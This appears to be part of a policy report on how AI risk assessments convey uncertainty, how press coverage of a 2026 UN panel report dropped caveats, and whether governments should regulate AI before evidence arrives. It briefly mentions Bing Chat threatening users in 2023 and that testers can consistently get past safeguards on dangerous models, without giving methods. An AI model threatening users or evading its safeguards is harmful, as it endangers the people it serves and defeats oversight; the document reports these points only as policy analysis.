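There is less evidence on how readers understand statements about expert disagreement. The closest is *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025), which reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. The experiments compared negative terms such as "unlikely", which the IPCC recommends for low probabilities, with equivalent positive terms such as "a small probability". Participants who read the negative terms thought that scientists agreed less and that the claim had less evidence behind it. The effect was weaker when the predicted outcome was higher than participants expected.

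Readers may see disagreement where the writers meant only a low probability. The experiments don't show how readers respond when an assessment openly reports that experts disagree, as the Safety Report does on loss of control. Readers might assume that experts are evenly divided when they aren't.

### The launch of the UN report

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, introduced the panel's report to journalists on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He told governments "Do not wait" and said near the end, "The science is here. We can no longer say we did not know." He also called the report preliminary and said the panel would keep working.

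Some of the panel's findings support him, and a government that ignores the problems they describe can't blame a lack of evidence. The United Nations report says that AI-made sexual images of children now circulate more often and that criminals use AI in cyberattacks. It also cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

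However, governments can still truthfully say that they don't know about the seven subjects in the panel's list of evidence gaps, which include productivity, jobs and the risk of a deliberate pandemic. The gap on governance makes "Do not wait" particularly hard to act on, because the panel found little evidence about which rules work. Its report therefore supports urgency better than it supports any particular law.

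Guterres's phrase "the science is here" suggests answers rather than open questions, though a defender could reasonably argue that governments now know which dangers are unresolved and can prepare for them. "Do not wait" is a political judgement, which he may offer as Secretary-General but the panel may not. Guterres addressed only one side of the evidence dilemma, the danger of waiting too long.

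The co-chairs made this division less clear. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations briefing, Maria Ressa repeated "We can no longer say we did not know" and called the report "the minimum we all agree on", but under the report's disclaimer, members do not have to endorse every point. Yoshua Bengio was more careful, telling reporters that AI progress might continue or stall, that he could not predict which, and that governments needed decisions that would hold up either way.

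Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, made the strongest claim. In the UN press release, he said that without the right institutions AI can displace workers and widen inequality, and that these realities were now "independently verified". But the panel had only reviewed other people's studies, and it lists AI's effects on jobs among the gaps in the evidence.

Of the ten journalists who asked questions at the briefing, only the last, from Ressa's news site Rappler, asked about the evidence gaps. Several others asked why the panel made no recommendations or what governments should do.

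### What the news accounts kept

The UN's own news service and IPS, an international news agency, both published long accounts of the launch. The table compares the press release with UN News' *‘The science is here’* and IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026):

| Qualification | Press release | UN News | IPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments face "great uncertainty" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
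| The report is preliminary | Yes | Only in the report's title | Yes |
| The panel makes no policy recommendations | No | No | Yes |
| AI progress could level off | No | No | Yes |
| The list of seven evidence gaps | No | No | No |

All three articles mention uncertainty in general terms but leave out the list of what is uncertain. IPS conveyed the uncertainty best, probably because its reporter attended the briefing and used Bengio's answers. Even so, its article ends with Guterres saying "Do not wait" and "We can no longer say we did not know".

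The panel is partly to blame, because it listed the gaps on page 45 and did not repeat them in the executive summary or the press release. Journalists on a deadline could easily have missed them.

Some sentences lost their qualifications when they were reported. The panel wrote that AI agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". UN News left out that condition and so presented the projection as an unconditional prediction.

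The panel itself dropped another qualification in the report's executive summary. In the section on mental health, the panel writes that court cases "allege" that chatbots' poor responses to suicidal thoughts led to deaths. The executive summary instead refers to severe mental health incidents "including documented deaths", a phrase that UN News repeated. The deaths may be well documented, but the courts still have to decide whether the chatbots' responses caused them.

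Headlines and opening lines can also change the message:

- The headline of Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, a UN News explainer, says the world "needs to act now", though the panel recommended nothing.
- Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026) opens with a warning that people will not share the benefits fairly unless governments invest. The panel had written more cautiously that fair distribution is "not automatic".
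- China Daily (2026) opens more neutrally, describing a preliminary assessment of opportunities and risks.

Coverage of the Safety Report in February shows that journalists can convey its uncertainty to readers. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) put the words "deeply uncertain" in its first sentence and quoted the report at length on gaps in the evidence. This may be partly because the Safety Report discusses those gaps in every section on risks, where a reporter is unlikely to miss them. But Computer Weekly also writes for technology professionals, who may be more patient with such detail.

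These six accounts can't show how the press as a whole covered the two assessments, because two came from the UN itself and none came from a major daily newspaper in Europe or North America.

### "No evidence of harm"

People often take "there is no evidence of harm" to mean that something is safe, even if hardly anyone has looked for harm.

At the UN briefing, a Reuters journalist was surprised that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had expressed so little concern about the AI gap between rich and poor countries. Bengio replied that economists wait for strong evidence, and that studies of AI and jobs take a year or two. The two institutions may therefore have expressed little concern because they lack recent data, rather than because there is little danger.

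How reassuring a negative result should be depends on how likely the study was to find the harm if it existed. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an AI product harms its users, and a study finds no harm. For simplicity, assume the study never reports harm where there is none.

| Chance that the study would detect a real harm | Chance of harm after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
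| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 44% |
| Nobody has done a study | 50% |

The headline "no evidence of harm" would be accurate in all four cases. The result of the laboratory trial of novices, for example, needs careful reading because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of their success rate.

The same mistake can make people too worried. Bengio told reporters that there was no evidence that AI progress had plateaued, but immediately added that companies could hit a wall the following month. Someone who heard only the first half might have concluded that progress was certain to continue.

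### "Cannot be ruled out"

The opposite mistake is to treat a harm as likely because scientists can't rule it out. In the press release, Bengio said that science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. He gave no probability, but UN News placed the quotation under the heading "Better world or catastrophic harm?", which makes the two outcomes sound about equally likely.

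Computer Weekly made a similar change in an otherwise careful article. It quoted the Safety Report's statement that AI "may shift earnings from labour to capital owners", then referred to "the prediction that AI is likely to exacerbate inequality". The stronger word may have come from the IMF, which the article also cited and which wrote that AI would "likely" worsen inequality.

Budescu's results suggest that even careful journalism would not fully solve this problem, because readers tend to overestimate low probabilities. But it would also be wrong to dismiss a harm because experts say only that they can't rule it out. Engineers can't rule out a bridge collapse either, but they can usually show that the chance is tiny, which nobody can yet do for a catastrophe caused by AI.

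### What would help readers

The experiments support a few changes in wording:

| Instead of | Write | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Very likely", with the definition elsewhere | "Very likely (more than 90%)" | Correct readings rose from 27% to 40% across the IPCC's terms |
| "There is some uncertainty about this figure" | "17% (range between 10% and 34%)" | A range reduced trust in the number less than a vague statement did |
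| "An estimated 116,000" | "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" | Readers who saw only the word "estimated" did not notice any extra uncertainty |
| "It is unlikely that" | "There is a small probability that" | Readers saw more scientific agreement and better evidence behind the claim |

All four changes take little effort, but authors shouldn't invent a number to use them. Where nobody knows the probability, a specific explanation of why is probably better than a vague remark. For example, authors could write, "We don't know whether AI helps trained biologists make a weapon, because nobody has published a laboratory trial with them." No one has tested whether readers understand this better, but they would at least learn what evidence is missing.

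Authors could also make qualifications harder to remove by putting them in the main verb. UN News cut the panel's opening "if", but kept "may" in a sentence about what AI may allow novices to do. One pair of sentences proves little, but an editor can delete a condition more easily than the main verb. The panel could also put its evidence gaps in the executive summary and the press release, where journalists look first.

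The panel could test its wording on government officials before it publishes its first full report in 2027. Governments are its main audience, and nobody yet knows how they read its work. The panel could randomly give each official one of two versions of a finding, then ask what probability it conveys and how good they think the evidence is. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one Budescu found, it would need about 200 officials in each group, and that many busy people may be hard to recruit.

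## Should governments act before the evidence is in?

Even when an assessment describes a danger clearly, governments often have to decide how to respond before anyone knows how likely the harm is or whether a given rule would prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting may leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. The 2026 edition adds that an ineffective early measure can become entrenched.

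Some people think governments should wait until harm has been demonstrated. Others want governments to act on any plausible risk of severe harm, because some losses are permanent. A third group would start with rules meant mainly to produce evidence.

### The case for waiting

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes and criticises both statements. The case for waiting is stronger than these short quotations suggest.

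A rule written early may regulate the wrong thing and then be hard to change. Some rules, for example, require extra checks for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which these thresholds don't count. Companies that have organised their compliance around the old threshold may resist a better one.

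Early rules can also hurt small companies most, because large ones can more easily afford lawyers and testing. If some small companies give up, the rule hurts the public even if the harm it was meant to prevent never comes.

The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues also quote, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the extra danger it poses compared with older technology. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues likewise tell policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but they are more willing to act early.

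Waiting would not leave AI unregulated, since laws on fraud, negligence and computer crime already apply. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that got into 5% to 10% of the machines on the internet within a day. A court convicted him under a computer crime law passed in 1986.

Bommasani and colleagues, however, tell this story as a warning against delay. Researchers had written about the internet's security problems since the 1970s, and the conviction did not fix them. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its basic design was very hard to change. Governments therefore risk entrenching a bad rule if they act too soon and a dangerous technology if they wait too long.

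Waiting for evidence works best when harms are common, visible and repairable. If AI reduces young people's employment in some occupation, statistics should show it while governments can still help most of those affected. Waiting works badly for rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without a disaster before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Those nine flights ruled out only failure rates above about 28%, with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/9)). Engineers had warned about safety, but the run of successes made their warnings easier to ignore.

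### The case for acting early

Evidence of harm can include predictions as well as damage that has already happened. Bommasani and colleagues note that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without seeing one explode. They also cite the Stern Review, a study of climate economics for the British government. It estimated that unchecked climate change could cost at least 5% of GDP a year, and up to 20% if wider damages are included, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%.

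These comparisons support acting on predictions, but only on good ones. Physicists understood nuclear fission, and climate economists could draw on models of how emissions warm the planet. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI model's abilities could lead to an epidemic or a loss of control.

Casper and colleagues give a different reason not to wait, which is that the existing evidence is biased. Researchers study what is easy to measure. They can easily count openly hostile statements about a social group, for example, but a model trained to avoid these may still express subtler prejudice in its choice of words. Companies also control much of the information. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and according to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. If governments act only on the evidence they have,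 they will tend to neglect harms that are hard to study or that companies prefer not to discuss.

They also compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics, printing statements about tobacco, climate change and AI side by side and inviting readers to guess which is which. The statements sound alike, but that doesn't make them equally wrong. When a doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without better evidence, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer for more than a decade, and the US Surgeon General had confirmed the link. The tobacco companies were hiding and disputing strong evidence, but there is not yet strong evidence of mass casualties from AI. The tobacco case is therefore a better argument for making companies disclose what they know than for restricting a product before anyone has evidence against it.

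People who favour early action also need to say how plausible a harm must be before a government acts on it. Almost any powerful technology could contribute to some disaster, so without a minimum, governments would have no way to choose between dangers. If they acted on all of them, they would block useful medicines and software too.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to delay substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because requiring developers to test, document and report can produce the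 missing knowledge.

They list 15 such measures, including government AI institutes, registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had at least partly adopted 14, while the UK and the United States each had only a government institute in place. California has since introduced several of the other measures through SB 53.

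Documentation matters in this plan because companies have a legal reason not to write down dangers. Lawyers commonly advise firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help someone who sues. If companies had a duty to document risks, they could not legally choose to leave them unrecorded. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a company's records with those of its competitors, so that unusually careless work would stand out.

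This position has support from people who started out more cautious about regulation. In 2024 a group of 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued that governments should demand strong evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues criticised the group's proposals as vague and complained that five of its members had not disclosed ties to companies. The next year, many of the same people co-wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which argues that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. It suggests that when experts disagree about a risk, policymakers should look for ways to speed up research. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments can help scientists to reach a consensus, including on what they don't know.

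One objection to reporting duties is that they are a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. That is less reassuring for small companies, but rules limited to the most advanced models would spare most of them. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They answer that it would do so by persuading people, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This is a good answer as long as officials are equally willing to drop a rule when the evidence is reassuring.

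A more serious problem is that process rules don't prevent harms that occur before the evidence is in. They improve later decisions, but a government still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

### What each measure can reveal

Four kinds of measure come up most often, and each one addresses a different gap:

| Measure | Question it helps to answer | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | What do developers already know about their models' risks? | Risks that developers haven't looked for |
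| Researcher access | Do outsiders find the same risks, or others? | Harm that appears only in widespread use |
| Adverse-event reporting | What goes wrong after release? | Harms that nobody notices or reports |
| If-then commitments | Has a model reached a level that calls for stronger safeguards? | Whether the chosen level was the right one |

Transparency among major AI developers was poor in 2024, according to an index cited in the California report. The 14 developers in the index scored an average of 31% for information about how they reduced risks and 15% for information about their models' effects on society.

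Access for researchers is partly a legal problem. Anyone can use most leading models, but many companies' terms of service forbid testing that would find dangerous flaws, so a researcher risks losing an account or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a "safe harbour", a promise of protection for people who test AI in good faith. Computer security researchers already have similar protection, and Bommasani and colleagues want AI researchers to have it too, along with a system for reporting what they find. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so telling only one developer isn't enough.

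Adverse-event reporting means collecting reports of things that go wrong in use, as health agencies do for medicines. Its designers must decide which events count, what a report must contain, who has to report and who sees the result. A useful model is airline safety in the United States, where pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which runs the system for the aviation regulator. People are more willing to admit a mistake if they aren't confessing to the agency that could punish them. A reporting duty would reduce but not remove the gaps in today's incident databases.

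If-then commitments are promises to take a particular action if a particular finding is made. For example, a developer might promise to strengthen security and monitor users more closely if its model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon. People who disagree about the danger can then agree in advance on what evidence would settle their disagreement. The commitment also gives the developer a reason to test whether the model can provide such help.

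### Have these measures worked?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to say how new laws in the EU, South Korea and California would affect developers' practices or actual harm. That was reasonable, since California's law, SB 53, had only just taken effect. At least 20 developers had published reports under a voluntary G7 scheme, but the reports varied greatly.

If-then commitments have produced some evidence. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks that set out how they would respond to dangerous capabilities. Developers who ran tests under such frameworks reported that their models were near or possibly past a threshold. The California report relied on these disclosures when it concluded that evidence of the danger had grown. Without the frameworks, the public might have learned much less.

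The evidence that companies keep the promises is weaker. Few outsiders have checked, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly. Unlike safety rules for aircraft and nuclear plants, the frameworks also rarely give a numerical limit for acceptable risk.

The gaps in access and reporting remained in July. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues listed secure access for independent testers and shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among the priorities. They also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Those incidents posed no evidence dilemma, because developers had methods to prevent them and didn't use them. More research would help less than a rule or penalty that made developers use those methods. Casper was a lead writer of the Consensus, so it is not independent support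 for his earlier paper.

### When is research worth waiting for?

A simple example makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that a measure costs 10, that the harm would cost 1,000, and that the measure would certainly prevent it. Acting pays if the expected harm is greater than the cost:

probability × 1,000 > 10, so probability > 1%.

If the measure would remove only a quarter of the risk, the probability of harm has to be above 4% to justify it. People can agree on how likely the harm is and still disagree about whether to act. Those who want to wait often expect early measures to work badly, which raises the threshold, while those who want to act often expect the harm to be larger, which lowers it.

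Research can improve the decision only if it could move the estimate across the threshold. Suppose the measure is fully effective and the current estimate is 3%. The government has no reason to wait for a study that might change the estimate to 2% or 5%, because it should act in either case. A study that might lower the estimate to 0.2% could save the cost of the measure.

Waiting also has a cost, because the harm may happen before the study is finished. Suppose now that the risk is 2% over ten years, spread evenly, and that the measure costs 1 a year. A study will show, with equal chances, that the ten-year risk is really 3.8% or only 0.2%. The average of the two is the present 2%. After the study, the government will use the measure if the risk is high and do without it if the risk is low. The expected total costs, leaving out the cost of the study itself, are:

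| Choice | If the study takes one year | If the study takes five years |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 20 | 20 |
| Act now and keep the measure for ten years | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 7.4 | 13 |
| Act now, then drop the measure if the study is reassuring | 6.4 | 8 |

For example, waiting one year exposes people to a 0.2% chance of the harm, an expected cost of 2. After that, the government either pays 9 for the remaining nine years of the measure or accepts a small remaining risk with an expected cost of 1.8. The average of these is 5.4, so the total expected cost of waiting is 7.4.

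Waiting is better than a permanent measure if the study is quick, and worse if it is slow. A provisional measure leads to the smallest loss in both cases, but only if the government would drop it if the study found it unnecessary. If the measure is likely to become permanent whatever the study finds, acting now leads to a loss of 10, and waiting a year for the study is better. The choice therefore depends on how hard both the rule and the harm would be to undo.

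When the evidence is incomplete, the better measures are those a government can introduce quickly and withdraw easily. An expiry date makes withdrawal easier, because the rule lapses unless legislators renew it, and they don't have to find time to repeal it. Studies of harms that could come soon should also be quick, even if that makes them less thorough.

The arithmetic is much less useful for the most extreme harms. If the harm would cost 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, a measure that costs 10 is worth taking when the probability of harm is above 0.001%. Nobody can say whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above or below that. If the imagined harm is large enough, the calculation will justify almost any measure, so a government should also ask whether there is a specific, credible way for the harm to happen.

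### "Could not rule out" as a rule for action

AI developers have already had to decide whether to act before the evidence is in. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote that its next model would quite possibly need stronger safeguards. Its policy required these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or similar weapons. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

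Other companies gave similar warnings that spring. In April, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google DeepMind warned that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that a version released within months might cut the cost of a serious attack to a tenth or less. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards that year because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with weapons.

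These companies were using the absence of proof of safety as a reason to act. This makes sense when the safeguard is a small burden and the possible harm is very large. In the example above, a government should act at any probability over 1%, and a developer that can't get its estimate below such a level shouldn't wait for proof of danger. The rule is also practical, because a company seldom has time for a large laboratory trial between finishing a model and releasing it. It gives developers a reason to improve their tests too, since they would need good evidence to release a model without the safeguards.

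The null result from the laboratory trial of novices, which had included Claude Opus 4, came out nine months after Anthropic's decision. It doesn't make the safeguards a mistake, because Anthropic couldn't have known the result and the trial could have missed a real effect. But it lowers the estimate of how much those models helped, and developers should take such results as seriously as alarming ones.

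"Could not rule out" is a weaker reason to act when the response is expensive. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with a "high" level of dangerous capability needed safeguards, while a "critical" level required halting development until the safeguards met a stricter standard. If a halt costs 300 and the harm would still cost 1,000, the probability of harm needed to justify acting rises from 1% to 30%. A "critical" capability might do far more harm, which would lower that threshold again. But a company or government that stops a valuable project needs to say roughly how likely and how large it thinks the harm is, not just that nobody has ruled it out.

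The phrase also becomes less informative as models improve. Now that models beat experts on most biology tests, companies will rarely be able to rule out that a leading model is dangerous, whether the actual danger is slight or severe. The rule would then no longer help a company decide which models need the most protection.

Companies often demand strong evidence that a model is harmless but seldom that its safeguards work, which is the greatest weakness of this approach. A developer that can't show its model is harmless adds filters and monitoring, then releases it, though it may not be able to rule out that someone will get past them. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues write that people can consistently circumvent the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities. A company that demands strong evidence that a model can't help an attacker should demand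 similar evidence that the safeguards will stop one.

People outside a company also have no established way to confirm, before release, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer chooses the test, decides whether the result is good enough and benefits from the release. Even an honest company may find it easier to add a safeguard than to ask whether that safeguard is enough.

When companies say they "could not rule out" a danger, they could make their decisions much easier to check by also publishing what test result would have satisfied them, how often testers got past the safeguards, and what evidence would lead them to relax or strengthen those safeguards. A regulator could require this without first deciding how dangerous a model is.
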